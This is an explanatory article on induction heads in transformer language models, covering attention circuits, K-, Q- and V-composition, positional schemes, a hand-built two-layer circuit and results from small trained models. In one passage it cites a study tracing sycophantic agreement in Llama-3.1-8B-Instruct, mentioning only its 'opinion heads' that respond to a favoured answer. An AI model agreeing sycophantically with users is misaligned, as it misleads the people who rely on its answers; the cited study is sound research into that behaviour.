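# Induction heads and the previous-token heads they depend on

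## Attention heads, the residual stream and the pattern that induction heads complete

An induction head is an attention head in a transformer language model that continues repeated text. If token B came right after token A earlier in the text and A appears again, the head raises the probability of B. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) first described such heads, in a small two-layer model. The name comes from inductive reasoning, because the head treats what followed A before as likely to follow it again. In the standard circuit, the induction head depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which records at each position which token came just before it. The induction head then compares the current token with those records.

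In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, which they define as a model predicting tokens late in a text better than tokens near its start. Their evidence was causal for small models without feed-forward layers, but mostly correlational for large models.

The first paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone* illustrates the behaviour well. The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into the units a model works on, splits "The Dursleys" into the four tokens "The", "D", "urs" and "leys". Very little in ordinary English suggests "leys" after "urs", so the name is hard to predict the first time it appears. The second time, the model can copy it from the earlier text. Olsson and colleagues tracked a model's loss on "leys" through training (the loss is the penalty for giving the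 true next token a low probability) and saw it fall sharply during the short period when induction heads form. Over the same period, the model got worse at predicting the first "Potter" after "Mrs". "Dursley" had followed both earlier cases of "Mrs", so the model now put its probability on "D". Such errors also help test for a copying rule, because a rule that repeats whatever came last time should make them when the text does not repeat.

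### Tokens, logits and the residual stream

A token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary, which has about 50,000 entries in the models that Elhage and colleagues analyzed. At every position in the text, the model outputs a score, called a logit, for each vocabulary entry as a candidate for the next token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials, so a component that adds to the logit of "leys" makes "leys" more probable and the other tokens less probable.

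Between the input and the logits, each position has a running vector, the residual stream. It starts as the embedding of the token at that position, and every layer adds its output to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the stream after layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\big(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k)\big),$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding and $h'_k$ is the stream just after the attention part of layer $k$. The MLP is the feed-forward block, which transforms each position separately; attention-only transformers leave it out. After the last layer an unembedding matrix $W_U$ maps the stream to the logits. The equation ignores layer normalisation, a rescaling that the model applies each time a layer reads the stream. Most of that operation folds into the neighbouring weights, and what remains is a scalar factor.

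Layers only add to the residual stream, so whatever an early layer writes stays available to later ones unless some layer cancels it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, while a single head reads and writes far fewer, often 64 or 128. Different components can therefore use different subspaces, and one position can hold the identity of its own token alongside that of another. Much of what a position holds may concern tokens elsewhere in the text, which is partly why Elhage and colleagues dropped the older term "embeddings" for these vectors.

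A model with no layers computes $W_U W_E$, the embedding followed directly by the unembedding. At best, it can learn how often each token follows each other token in the training data. Adding feed-forward blocks does not remove this limit, because they also process one position at a time. The model needs an attention head to use information from earlier tokens, such as the earlier "leys".

### One attention head, step by step

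Suppose the model has just read the second "urs", at position $i$, and let $x_j$ be the residual stream at position $j$. The head does the following.

1. It multiplies the current vector by a query matrix, $q_i = W_Q x_i$, and every vector up to and including the current one by a key matrix, $k_j = W_K x_j$. Later positions are out of bounds.
2. It scores each position by the dot product of query and key, $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the width of the head.
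3. It applies the softmax to these scores. The result is a set of attention weights $A_{ij}$ that are positive and sum to one.
4. It computes a value vector at each position, $v_j = W_V x_j$, and takes their weighted average, $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$.
5. It multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds $W_O r_i$ to the stream at position $i$.

The softmax in step 3 makes the attention a match receives depend on the number and scores of the other positions. A position with score 5, when all others score 0, takes 94% of the attention among ten positions but only 13% among a thousand. The softmax also makes the weights sum to one, so a head must attend to something even when there is no match. In that case, an induction head attends to the first token, usually a fixed BOS (beginning-of-sequence) token, whose value vector is small, so the head adds almost nothing. Raw attention maps can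 therefore be misleading, so Elhage and colleagues scale each weight by the length of the value vector before plotting it.

Substituting the definitions into steps 2 and 5 shows that the four matrices only ever act in two pairs:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top (W_Q^\top W_K)\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,(W_O W_V)\, x_j .$$

The product $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$ is the core of the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. The product $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$ is the core of the OV circuit, which determines what the head writes once it has attended. Elhage and colleagues justify treating the two circuits separately with a thought experiment in which they run an attention-only model once, record all its attention weights, and run it again with those weights held fixed. In the second run, the logits are a linear function of the tokens (up to normalisation),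 and of the two circuits only the OV circuit still affects the computation.

In the first layer, the residual stream contains little besides token embeddings, so both of a head's circuits become tables over the vocabulary. The table $W_E^\top W_{QK} W_E$ gives an attention score for every pair of tokens. The table $W_U W_{OV} W_E$ gives the effect of each attended token on each logit. With 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries. A head copies if its OV table tends to be positive along the diagonal, so that attending to "leys" raises the logit of "leys". Elhage and colleagues summarize the OV table by its eigenvalues, and take mostly positive ones as a sign that the head copies on average. They call this strong evidence but not proof, because a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the logits of some tokens it should copy.

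*Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) attributes an induction head's prefix matching, the choice of where to attend, to its QK circuit, and its copying to its OV circuit. In the example, the QK circuit must make the second "urs" attend to the first "leys", and the OV circuit must then raise the logit for "leys".

Short accounts are sometimes unclear about which position an induction head attends to. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, first describes the head as attending to the earlier A and copying the token after it, then a few lines later describes it as attending to B. Only the second description can be right, because a head copies from the position it attends to, and the residual stream at the earlier A cannot contain the actual next token, since no position receives information from later ones.

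The head has to attend to "leys" because of the token before it. The embedding of "leys" contains no information about that token, so an earlier component has to add it to the residual stream at that position.

### Three ways for one head to feed another

Heads within a layer run in parallel and cannot read each other's output, but a head in a later layer reads a stream that earlier heads have already changed. Let $B_{jm}$ be the attention weights of one earlier head and $W^{(1)}_{OV}$ its OV matrix. Leaving out everything else, the later head sees

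$$y_j = x_j + \sum_m B_{jm}\, W^{(1)}_{OV}\, x_m$$

at position $j$. It uses this vector in three roles: as the source of its query, of its keys and of its values. Elhage and colleagues name a kind of composition after each.

In K-composition, the earlier head's output feeds the keys, so the score contains the term $x_i^\top W_{QK} \sum_m B_{jm} W^{(1)}_{OV} x_m$ (omitting the constant factor $1/\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$). If the earlier head is a previous-token head, $B_{jm}$ is close to one at $m = j-1$ and close to zero elsewhere, and the term reduces to $x_i^\top W_{QK} W^{(1)}_{OV}\, x_{j-1}$. This term compares the current token with the token *before* position $j$, but the head still attends to $j$. In the example, "urs" matches the record of "urs" stored at "leys". The match requires both heads to use the same part of the residual stream for the record. *A Primer on the Inner Workings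 of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes the previous-token head as writing into the subspace that the induction head's QK circuit reads.

In Q-composition, the earlier head's output feeds the later head's query, so it changes what the later head matches against at all earlier positions. An earlier head might copy the preceding token "D" into the current position. The later head can then match on "D" and "urs" together if the keys also contain both. Or a duplicate-token head, which attends from a token to its earlier copies, might copy the position of the earlier "urs" into the current position. The attention score can also contain a term in which composition affects both the query and the key.

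V-composition changes what the later head moves without changing its attention weights. The later head's output gains the term $\sum_m (AB)_{im}\, W^{(2)}_{OV} W^{(1)}_{OV}\, x_m$, where $AB$ is the product of the two attention patterns and $W^{(2)}_{OV}$ belongs to the later head. The two heads together act like one extra head with its own attention pattern and OV matrix, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head. For example, two previous-token heads in a row make a virtual head that fetches the token two places back. Elhage and colleagues suggest this may be why they often see heads that attend one place back but not heads that attend two places back. The number of pairs of heads that can compose this way grows with the square of the number of layers, so virtual heads may matter more in deep models, though they contributed only slightly in the small model where Elhage and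 colleagues checked.

K-composition and Q-composition let attention depend on more than the two positions it connects, which no single head can do alone. V-composition chains two movements of information, and the result is still a movement of information, like that of a single head.

### Where position enters

A previous-token head must attend from each position to the one just before it, regardless of which tokens are there. Attention as described so far cannot do this, because the dot products don't depend on token order. Transformers add position information in several ways, and the choice limits which induction circuits a model can form.

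GPT-2 and the original transformer add a positional embedding to the token embedding before the first layer, so the residual stream carries position like any other information. A head can use this information to choose where to attend, and can also copy it from one token position to another, much as a program copies a memory address.

The small models that Anthropic built for its two papers add the position vector only when a head computes its queries and keys, not its values. Position can therefore affect where a head attends, but the residual stream contains no position vector for the head to copy.

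Rotary encoding also keeps position out of the residual stream. It rotates the query and key vectors by angles proportional to their positions, so their dot product depends on the distance between those positions. A head can then easily attend more to the previous token.

Additive position vectors also let a head attend at a fixed offset, provided that they are sinusoidal. If position $j$ has the coordinates $(\cos\omega j, \sin\omega j)$ for each of several frequencies $\omega$, moving one place along rotates each pair through the angle $\omega$. Rotation is linear, so $W_{QK}$ can include it, and the positional part of the score can be $\sum_\omega \cos(\omega(i-1-j))$. This sum is largest at $j = i-1$, where every cosine equals one. Elhage and colleagues say their models can learn heads that attend to a relative position in this way.

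K-composition with a previous-token head works under all of these schemes, because that head uses position only to decide where to attend, and what it writes is a token's identity. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) compares this circuit with one that uses a duplicate-token head and needs position vectors in the residual stream. In the second circuit, the duplicate-token head attends from the current "urs" to the earlier one and writes the earlier token's *positional embedding* into the current position. The induction head uses that embedding, shifted by one place, as a query, and so attends to "leys" without using any record of what came before "leys". Olsson and colleagues report evidence for this circuit in GPT-2 and point out that their own models could not have learned it. Checking a model's positional scheme therefore rules out some possible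 circuits before anyone examines individual heads.

### Two definitions of an induction head

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by two behaviours on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The first is prefix matching, in which the head attends to the token that would come next if the sequence went on repeating. The second is copying, in which the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to. (The published definition of prefix matching refers to tokens that "were followed by" the current one, which would mean the token before the current token's earlier occurrence instead of the one after it. The next sentence in the paper gives the intended target.) Real heads meet both conditions only to a degree, so researchers score each head on both.

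The test uses random tokens to rule out attention based on learned associations between tokens. On ordinary text, a head could attend from "Barack" to an earlier "Obama" because its weights associate the two names, without using the fact that they appeared together earlier in the text. The test must check both prefix matching and copying because many transformer heads copy without matching prefixes, and in models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads that match prefixes but lower the attended token's logit.

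The mechanistic definition comes from Elhage and colleagues' account of how these heads work. Its central point is that the key at each position describes the preceding token. In the minimal case, a previous-token head does the shifting through K-composition, the matrix $W_{QK} W^{(1)}_{OV}$ gives high scores when the two tokens it compares are the same, and the induction head's OV circuit copies the attended token. Showing that a head fits this description requires finding the earlier head and the connection between the two, either in the weights or by intervention. The account is only loosely a definition. Olsson and colleagues later conceded that the first paper had been vague and had applied the name to a cluster of behaviours and mechanisms that tended to occur together. They chose the behavioural definition because analysing weights is much harder in large models with feed-forward layers,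 and at the time they could not reverse engineer induction heads in any model with such layers.

A head can pass the behavioural test while its wiring remains unknown, because the test records where the head attends but not how the attention score was produced. Strong attention from "urs" to "leys" could come from a previous-token head, from several heads that each cover the last few tokens, from a copied position, or from something a feed-forward block computed. Elhage and colleagues give a related warning about attention maps. An induction head's map points at "leys", and a reader who looks only at the map will miss that the decisive token was the one before it. Barez and colleagues reserve the word "behavioural" for methods that treat a model as a black box. The test of Olsson and colleagues does look inside the model, but it examines only one head and none of the computation upstream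 of it.

In small attention-only models, where both definitions apply, Olsson and colleagues found that the behavioural scores correlate well with measures taken from the weights. I think it is reasonable to infer that the two definitions also agree in large models, but this inference does not identify the earlier heads.

Recent work mostly identifies induction heads by their behaviour. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) scores all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on repeated random tokens and counts a head as an induction head if it exceeds the 95th percentile on both prefix matching and copying. Seven heads pass this test. The paper uses it to check whether ten "opinion heads", which respond when a prompt names a favoured answer, are induction heads, and none of the ten passed. The test suits that purpose but would be less suitable for counting induction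 heads, because a percentile cutoff lets about 51 heads through on each measure in any model of this size, however strong or weak their scores.

*Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) studies a small trained model. Around training step 200, just as the loss drops, heads in the first layer start attending to the previous token and heads in the second layer start attending to the token after the match. The paper takes this as confirmation that the two compose. Composition would produce this layer order and shared timing, but attention patterns alone cannot show that the second layer's keys read what the first layer wrote. Testing that would require multiplying out the weights between the two heads, or altering the first head's output and checking whether the second head's attention changes.

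## A two-layer induction circuit built by hand

Two attention heads, one in each of two layers, can complete a repeated pair of tokens, and their weights are simple enough to write by hand. In the sequence BOS A B C D A, the model has just read the second A and should predict B.

The circuit below follows the conventions of *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), a collection of algorithms written directly into transformer weights. Each of the five tokens is a one-hot vector, with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and each layer writes only into coordinates that are still empty. At each position, the residual stream has three blocks of five coordinates. The token block holds the current token, the previous block will hold the token before it, and the output block will hold the prediction. The unembedding reads only the output block. The circuit has no feed-forward layers,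 and position affects only the attention scores of layer 1.

### Running the circuit

The head in layer 1 attends one place back. Its OV circuit copies the token block of the attended position into the previous block of the current one. If its attention is perfectly sharp, the stream then contains:

| Position | Token block | Previous block | Output block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BOS | BOS | empty |
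| 2 | A | BOS | empty |
| 3 | B | A | empty |
| 4 | C | B | empty |
| 5 | D | C | empty |
| 6 | A | D | empty |

(Position 1 has no predecessor, so BOS attends to itself.)

The head in layer 2 takes its query from the token block and its keys from the previous block. Its score is β if the two match and 0 if they don't, with the usual factor $1/\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$ absorbed into β. At position 6 the query is A, and only position 3 has A in its previous block. With β = 5, the attention weight on B is

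$$\frac{e^5}{e^5 + 5} \approx \frac{148.4}{153.4} \approx 0.967,$$

and each of the other five positions gets about 0.0065. The OV circuit copies the token blocks into the output block in these proportions, so the output block holds 0.967 for B, 0.013 for A (which occupies two positions) and 0.0065 for each of the others.

These numbers are logits, so an attention weight of 0.967 does not give B a probability of 0.967. If the OV circuit copies at a gain of 1, the final softmax gives B a probability of 0.39. At a gain of 10 the probability exceeds 0.999, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens it falls to about 0.24, because so many other tokens have logits near zero.

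### Longer contexts need larger scores

The attention softmax has the same problem. With $n$ keys and one match, the match receives

$$w = \frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + n - 1}.$$

At β = 5 this gives 0.967 for six keys and, as noted earlier, only 0.13 for 1,000. Setting $w = 0.95$ gives $e^\beta = 19(n-1)$, so

$$\beta = \ln\big(19(n-1)\big),$$

which is about 4.6 for six keys and 9.9 for 1,000. Every tenfold increase in length adds another 2.3. Since β is a fixed property of the weights, a circuit tuned for short texts becomes less focused on long ones.

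Yang and colleagues give a general version of this result. If the best score exceeds all others by at least γ, the softmax weights differ from hard attention by at most $2ne^{-\gamma}$, summed over all $n$ positions. For 1,000 keys and β = 9.85, the bound is 0.105 and the exact difference is 0.100. They set the gap to $\ln 8N$ to retrieve a single bit reliably from up to $N$ positions. This keeps the error within 1/4, so a feed-forward layer can round the result to 0 or 1. They also point out that with limited numerical precision, a large enough gap makes the small exponentials round to zero, so soft attention becomes exactly hard.

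*How Transformers Get Rich* (Wang, E and colleagues, 2024) proves that a two-layer transformer with one head per layer and no feed-forward layers can approximate an induction head with an error that does not depend on sequence length. This does not contradict the conclusion above, because the paper defines the target induction head as a softmax average over earlier tokens, with a fixed score matrix. As the text grows, the target's attention spreads out just as the circuit's does, so the two stay close. The theorem does not show that either still picks out B.

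Wang and colleagues' construction does avoid the length problem in layer 1. A previous-token head that scores the right position β and every other position 0 needs a larger β in longer texts, as the second head does. Their head instead subtracts a penalty $p$ from the score for each additional step back, and excludes the current position. The attention weights form a geometric series, so the previous token receives a weight of at least $1 - e^{-p}$ however long the text is. With a penalty of 3, that weight is at least 0.95.

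A slightly blurred record has little effect on layer 2. With $p = 3$, the previous block at B contains about 0.95 of A and 0.05 of BOS, and the block at C also contains a trace of A. With β = 5, layer 2 then gives B a weight of 0.957 instead of 0.967.

### Two successors, or none

Suppose the text is BOS A B A C A, where B and C each follow A once. Positions 3 and 5 both have A in their previous blocks, and each receives $e^5/(2e^5 + 4) \approx 0.49$ of the attention, so the circuit raises the logits of B and C equally.

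If B had followed A three times and C had followed it once, B would receive about three quarters of the attention and C one quarter. The final softmax can greatly enlarge this difference because it exponentiates the logits. At a gain of 10, the logits would be about 7.5 and 2.5, which makes B about 150 times as probable as C.

Formal definitions disagree about what an induction head should do with several matches. Wang and colleagues score all of them equally, as this circuit does, and criticise earlier definitions for using only the most recent one. Yang and colleagues build a most-recent version and a most-frequent version. In their example ACABDACDCA, the ninth token is C, which A followed the first time and D the second. The most-recent version predicts D. The most-frequent version counts every pair of adjacent tokens, finds a tie, and resolves it alphabetically in favour of A. (In describing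 the most-recent version they call the current token the key and the stored predecessor the query, the reverse of the usual labels. The scores are the same either way.)

The version that attends to the most recent match adds a bonus to each score that grows with position but never exceeds the gap between a match and a mismatch. This works well with hard attention, which selects the highest score however small the margin, but a softmax needs a very large bonus. If the bonus rises evenly from 0 to β over 1,000 positions, two adjacent matches differ by β/1000, and giving the later one 19 times the weight of the earlier one requires a β of about 2,900.

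Now suppose A has not appeared before, as in BOS B C D E A. Every score is zero, so the head spreads its attention evenly and copies a little of everything in the context. In Yang and colleagues' version, which breaks ties by choosing the most recent position, the head attends to the current position and the circuit predicts A again.

When there is no match, the hand-built head can instead attend mostly to BOS, as trained heads usually do. To allow this, the BOS key gets the same score θ for every query, and its value vector is zero. The query can supply this constant because the coordinates of a one-hot token block always sum to 1. Without a match, BOS receives 95% of the attention if $\theta = \ln(19(n-1))$.

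The resting place also competes with real matches. With six keys θ is 4.6, and if β stays at 5, B's weight in the original example drops to 0.60. Restoring it to 0.95 requires

$$\beta = \ln\big(19(e^\theta + n - 2)\big),$$

or about 7.5 for six keys and 12.8 for 1,000. In both cases the resting place adds about 3 to the score that a match needs.

### The same circuit in general weights

Nothing so far depends on the blocks themselves. Let $t_i$ be the one-hot vector of the token at position $i$, $W_{OV}$ the OV matrix of the previous-token head and $W_{QK}$ the QK matrix of the induction head. Leaving out position vectors, the second layer sees

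$$y_j = W_E t_j + W_{OV} W_E\, t_{j-1}.$$

The score $y_i^\top W_{QK}\, y_j$ then has four terms:

$$\begin{aligned}
s_{ij} ={}& t_i^\top W_E^\top W_{QK} W_E\, t_j \;+\; t_i^\top W_E^\top W_{QK} W_{OV} W_E\, t_{j-1} \\
&+ t_{i-1}^\top W_E^\top W_{OV}^\top W_{QK} W_E\, t_j \;+\; t_{i-1}^\top W_E^\top W_{OV}^\top W_{QK} W_{OV} W_E\, t_{j-1}.
\end{aligned}$$

The first term compares the two tokens directly. The second is K-composition, the third is Q-composition, and the fourth uses the earlier head on both sides. In the hand-built circuit only the second survives. The first vanishes because the embedding puts nothing in the previous block, where the keys come from. The other two vanish because the earlier head writes nothing into the token block, where the query comes from. What remains is

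$$s_{ij} = t_i^\top M\, t_{j-1}, \qquad M = W_E^\top W_{QK} W_{OV} W_E .$$

This is the K-composition term introduced earlier, written as a bilinear form over the vocabulary. The entry of $M$ for tokens $a$ and $b$ gives the score that a current $a$ assigns to whatever followed $b$. Writing out the token and previous blocks confirms the value for the hand-built circuit:

$$W_{QK} = \beta\begin{pmatrix} 0 & I \\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix},\quad W_{OV} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ I & 0\end{pmatrix},\quad W_E = \begin{pmatrix} I \\ 0\end{pmatrix} \;\Rightarrow\; M = \beta I .$$

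If the previous-token head spreads its attention over several tokens, with weights $B_{jm}$, the score becomes the weighted average $\sum_m B_{jm}\, t_i^\top M\, t_m$. Wang and colleagues allow any matrix in place of $M$. Positive off-diagonal entries let the head match a token to a similar one, so "cat" could retrieve what followed "cats". Elhage and colleagues multiplied out a matrix of this form to check the explanation in a trained model.

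A real model cannot have $M = \beta I$ exactly. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the three blocks would need 150,000 coordinates, more than the residual streams of real models have. The head is a tighter constraint because its queries and keys have perhaps 64 dimensions, which limits $M$ to rank 64, while the identity matrix has rank 50,000.

### Nearly orthogonal embeddings instead of blocks

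Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, explain how the circuit can work without separate blocks. They give every token a random vector of $d$ coordinates, each with variance $1/d$. Each vector has length close to 1, and the dot product of two different vectors is of order $1/\sqrt{d}$, or about 0.09 for $d = 128$. The vectors are therefore almost orthogonal, even when there are far more of them than dimensions.

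A weight matrix can then work as an associative memory, a store of paired vectors. To store the pair $(u, v)$, add the outer product $v u^\top$ to the matrix. For a matrix with many stored pairs,

$$W = \sum_k v_k u_k^\top, \qquad W u_a = v_a (u_a^\top u_a) + \sum_{k \ne a} v_k (u_k^\top u_a) \approx v_a ,$$

because the first dot product is close to 1 and the others are close to 0. If the input is a sum of several vectors, the matrix acts on each of them separately, and the ones that match nothing add only a little noise.

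The previous block also needs a replacement, because the stream must represent "this token is A" differently from "the token before this was A". Bietti and colleagues point out that a random OV matrix can do this. Multiplying A's embedding $e_A$ by a random matrix gives a new vector of about the same length that is almost orthogonal to $e_A$ and all the other embeddings, so $W_{OV} e_A$ can serve as the record "A came before".

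With position vectors $p_t$ and output embeddings $o_a$ (the rows of the unembedding), the circuit needs three stored lists:

$$W_{QK}^{(1)} = \sum_t p_t\, p_{t-1}^\top, \qquad W_{QK}^{(2)} = \sum_a e_a (W_{OV} e_a)^\top, \qquad W_O^{(2)} = \sum_a o_a (W_V^{(2)} e_a)^\top .$$

The first list pairs each position with the one before it. The second list pairs each token with its own "came before" record. The third list pairs the second head's value output for each token with that token's output embedding, so attending to B raises B's logit. Substituting the second list into $M$ gives entries close to 1 on the diagonal and close to 0 elsewhere. Multiplying the list by β gives approximately the hand-built circuit.

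Yang and colleagues show that $N$ vectors can be almost orthogonal in a number of dimensions that grows only with $\log N$. But if the vectors overlap by as much as 1/4, the guaranteed gap between a match and a mismatch shrinks from 1 to 1/2, and the scale has to double to compensate. Bietti and colleagues assume that the dimension $d$ is large enough for their full circuit and leave the exact requirement to later work.

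The memory is also linear, so its response to two tokens together is the sum of its responses to each. This limits circuits that must match more than one preceding token.

### What small trained models learn

To test the account, Bietti and colleagues generated sequences from the character statistics of Shakespeare, with a vocabulary of 65 characters. In each sequence they picked a few trigger characters and chose an output character for each, which followed the trigger every time it appeared. They drew the outputs again for every sequence, so a model could learn them only from that sequence.

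An ordinary two-layer transformer, with one head per layer and feed-forward blocks, predicted these outputs after their first occurrence with over 99% accuracy when every sequence used the same triggers and 95% when the triggers varied. A one-layer model reached about 55%. Attention maps showed the expected pattern of a previous-token head followed by an induction head.

The second head was active only on the triggers when they were fixed, but on every repeated character when they varied. The stored-list account predicts this, because the sum in $W_{QK}^{(2)}$ needs to include only the tokens that the task requires the head to match. However, attention maps alone do not show that the weights have this form.

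Bietti and colleagues trained a simplified model with $d = 128$. They froze the embeddings and several other matrices at random values, and trained the three matrices above together with one linear feed-forward layer. They then tested each matrix by checking whether each input on its list gave the correct partner the highest score. The matrices learned most of the predicted pairs. Associations were weaker for late positions and for rare triggers such as capital letters, because the model had fewer chances to learn them.

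Freezing some matrices for the first 300 steps showed the order in which the circuit's parts learn. The output matrix has to learn first. It can do so while attention is still uniform because, when the answer is B, B is certain to be somewhere in the context, while other tokens appear only as often as usual. Averaged over many sequences, this difference teaches the matrix to copy. Once copying works, more attention to B's position improves the prediction, which trains the second head to match. The first head sharpens last. In an idealised setting with a single trigger and a large vocabulary, the paper shows that one gradient step on each matrix, in this order, produces the circuit.

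The formulas fit less well when all parts of the simplified model train together. The feed-forward layer learns the ordinary character statistics early, then competes with the induction head's output matrix, and both drift slightly from their predicted forms.

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) examined trained weights more directly in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*. They trained a standard two-layer attention-only model, with one head per layer, to read a list of item-label pairs and give the label of a queried item. They then rewrote its weight matrices in terms of token and position vectors. The first layer's scores were concentrated just off the diagonal of the position table, so each position attended to the one before. The second layer matched the query to the item the first layer had retrieved, and the output layer returned the label.

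In a simplified version that keeps each layer's output in separate coordinates, they proved that training from zero weights on suitably symmetric data can change only 19 independent quantities, whatever the size of the model. Only three of these became large, and they correspond to the three strengths in the hand-built circuit: how sharply layer 1 attends to the previous position, the match score β, and the gain on copying. Training only these three produced nearly the same loss curve, but slightly faster. The task is much simpler than predicting free text, though, because the model makes one prediction per sequence and the answer is always in the list.

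The roles are harder to assign when each layer has more heads. When Bietti and colleagues gave each layer four heads, one first-layer head did most of the attending to the previous token, but several second-layer heads shared the induction behaviour.

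## The two-layer attention-only model in which induction heads were found

Elhage and colleagues trained small transformers on ordinary text and worked out from the weights how these models predict the next token. The models have zero, one or two attention layers and no feed-forward layers. Most have 12 heads per layer, each 64 dimensions wide, and a residual stream of 12 × 64 = 768 dimensions. They take up to 2,048 tokens at once. Their residual streams contain no position vectors.

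Induction heads appeared only in models with at least two layers. One-layer models also copy earlier text, but in a cruder way.

### One layer: bigrams and skip-trigrams

With its attention weights held fixed, a one-layer model is a product of three linear steps: the embedding, the attention layer and the unembedding. Multiplying out the product gives a sum,

$$\text{logits}_i = W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_j A^h_{ij}\; W_U W^h_{OV} W_E\, t_j ,$$

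where $t_i$ is the one-hot vector of the token at position $i$ and $h$ runs over the heads. Each term follows one path from an input token to the logits, and Elhage and colleagues call the method path expansion.

The first term, the direct path, is all that a model with no layers computes, so it can represent only bigram statistics, or how often one token follows another. It often stores pairs that general grammar rules don't explain, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama".

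Every other term links the token the head attends to, the current token and a candidate for the next token. Elhage and colleagues call such a triple a skip-trigram, because any amount of text may separate the first token from the other two. One example is "Israel … K nes". If the current token is "K" and "Israel" came earlier, a head raises the logit of "nes", which continues "Knesset".

In the one-layer model, 10 of the 12 heads mostly copy. Their OV circuits raise the logit of the attended token, and their QK circuits attend only to tokens that could plausibly come next. This copying comes closest to induction when the tokenizer splits a rare word. "Ralph" after a space is one token, but at the start of a paragraph it becomes "R" and "alph". Some heads attend from "R" to an earlier "Ralph" and predict "alph". This works only if the weights store a link between "R" and "Ralph", whereas an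 induction head can continue pairs of tokens that never occurred together in training.

Skip-trigrams also produce a characteristic error. Suppose one head helps the model complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The QK circuit sets how strongly "in" and "at" attend to "keep" ($A_{\text{in}}$ and $A_{\text{at}}$), and the OV circuit sets how much attending to "keep" raises the logits of "mind" and "bay" ($m$ and $b$). The head changes the difference between the two logits by $A_{\text{in}}(m-b)$ after "in" and by $A_{\text{at}}(m-b)$ after "at". Attention weights are positive, so both changes have the same sign. If the head favours "mind" after "in", it also favours "mind" after "at". A head that raises both correct phrases must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

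Other parts of the model can reduce the error. The direct path can favour "bay" after "at", but it does so whether or not "keep" appears. A second head could handle one of the two phrases separately, though the model might otherwise use that head for something else. Elhage and colleagues found many errors of this kind in the weights but did not measure how much they increased the model's loss.

Elhage and colleagues compare understanding the one-layer model to understanding a giant linear regression, where every weight has a clear meaning but there are far too many to hold in mind. The comparison somewhat understates the difficulty because skip-trigrams compete with each other, unlike the terms of a regression. Each attention weight, they note, depends on the scores of all the tokens in the context. If "keep" has a score of 5 and nine other tokens score 0, "keep" gets 94% of the attention.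 Adding a token with a score of 10 cuts this to less than 1%. If the head writes nothing when it attends to the added token, the skip-trigram now has almost no effect, and no single entry in the tables shows this.

### Expanding the second layer

Without composition, a two-layer model would just have more heads for skip-trigrams. Expanding the logits of the model with composition gives one term for the direct path, 24 for individual heads and 144 for pairs of heads, one from each layer. The pairs are the virtual attention heads that V-composition creates.

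The larger change is in how the second layer decides where to attend. Its queries and keys can each draw on the token embedding directly or on the output of any of the 12 first-layer heads. That makes 13 sources on each side, so the attention score of a second-layer head expands into 13 × 13 = 169 terms. Elhage and colleagues write each one in the form $A_q \otimes A_k \otimes W$, which contributes

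$$\sum_m \sum_n (A_q)_{im}\,(A_k)_{jn}\; t_m^\top W\, t_n$$

to the score between the current position $i$ and an earlier position $j$. The matrix $A_q$ records which positions supplied the information in the query, $A_k$ does the same for the key, and $W$ gives a score for every pair of tokens. The identity matrix, Id, in either of the first two places means that the information comes from the position's own token.

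The term $\text{Id} \otimes \text{Id} \otimes W$ compares the two tokens directly, as a one-layer model does. The induction term is

$$\text{Id} \otimes A^{h_{-1}} \otimes W, \qquad W = W_E^\top W_{QK} W^{h_{-1}}_{OV} W_E ,$$

where $h_{-1}$ is a previous-token head. This is the K-composition term of the hand-built circuit, and $W$ is the matrix called $M$ there. Id leaves the query at the current token, and $A^{h_{-1}}$ shifts the key by one place.

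The first-layer head in the trained model is less precise than the hand-built one. It attends mostly to the previous token, but also a little to the current token and the one two places back. Spreading attention slightly in this way has little effect on where the second layer attends, as the hand-built circuit showed.

Other terms could match more context. For example, $A^{h_{-1}} \otimes A^{h_{-2}} \otimes W$ compares the token before the current one with the token two places before position $j$. Adding this term to the induction term would favour positions where both of the last two tokens match. Elhage and colleagues suspect that some other two-layer models use such a term, because those models develop a head that attends slightly further back than the previous token.

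### Measuring composition

Elhage and colleagues needed to find out which of these possible connections the trained model uses. For K-composition, they measured how strongly a second-layer head's keys read what a first-layer head writes:

$$\frac{\lVert W^{(2)}_{QK}\, W^{(1)}_{OV} \rVert_F}{\lVert W^{(2)}_{QK} \rVert_F \;\lVert W^{(1)}_{OV} \rVert_F} .$$

The Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The product is small if the first head writes into directions that don't affect the second head's keys. Q-composition uses the transpose of $W^{(2)}_{QK}$ in place of $W^{(2)}_{QK}$, and V-composition uses $W^{(2)}_{OV}$.

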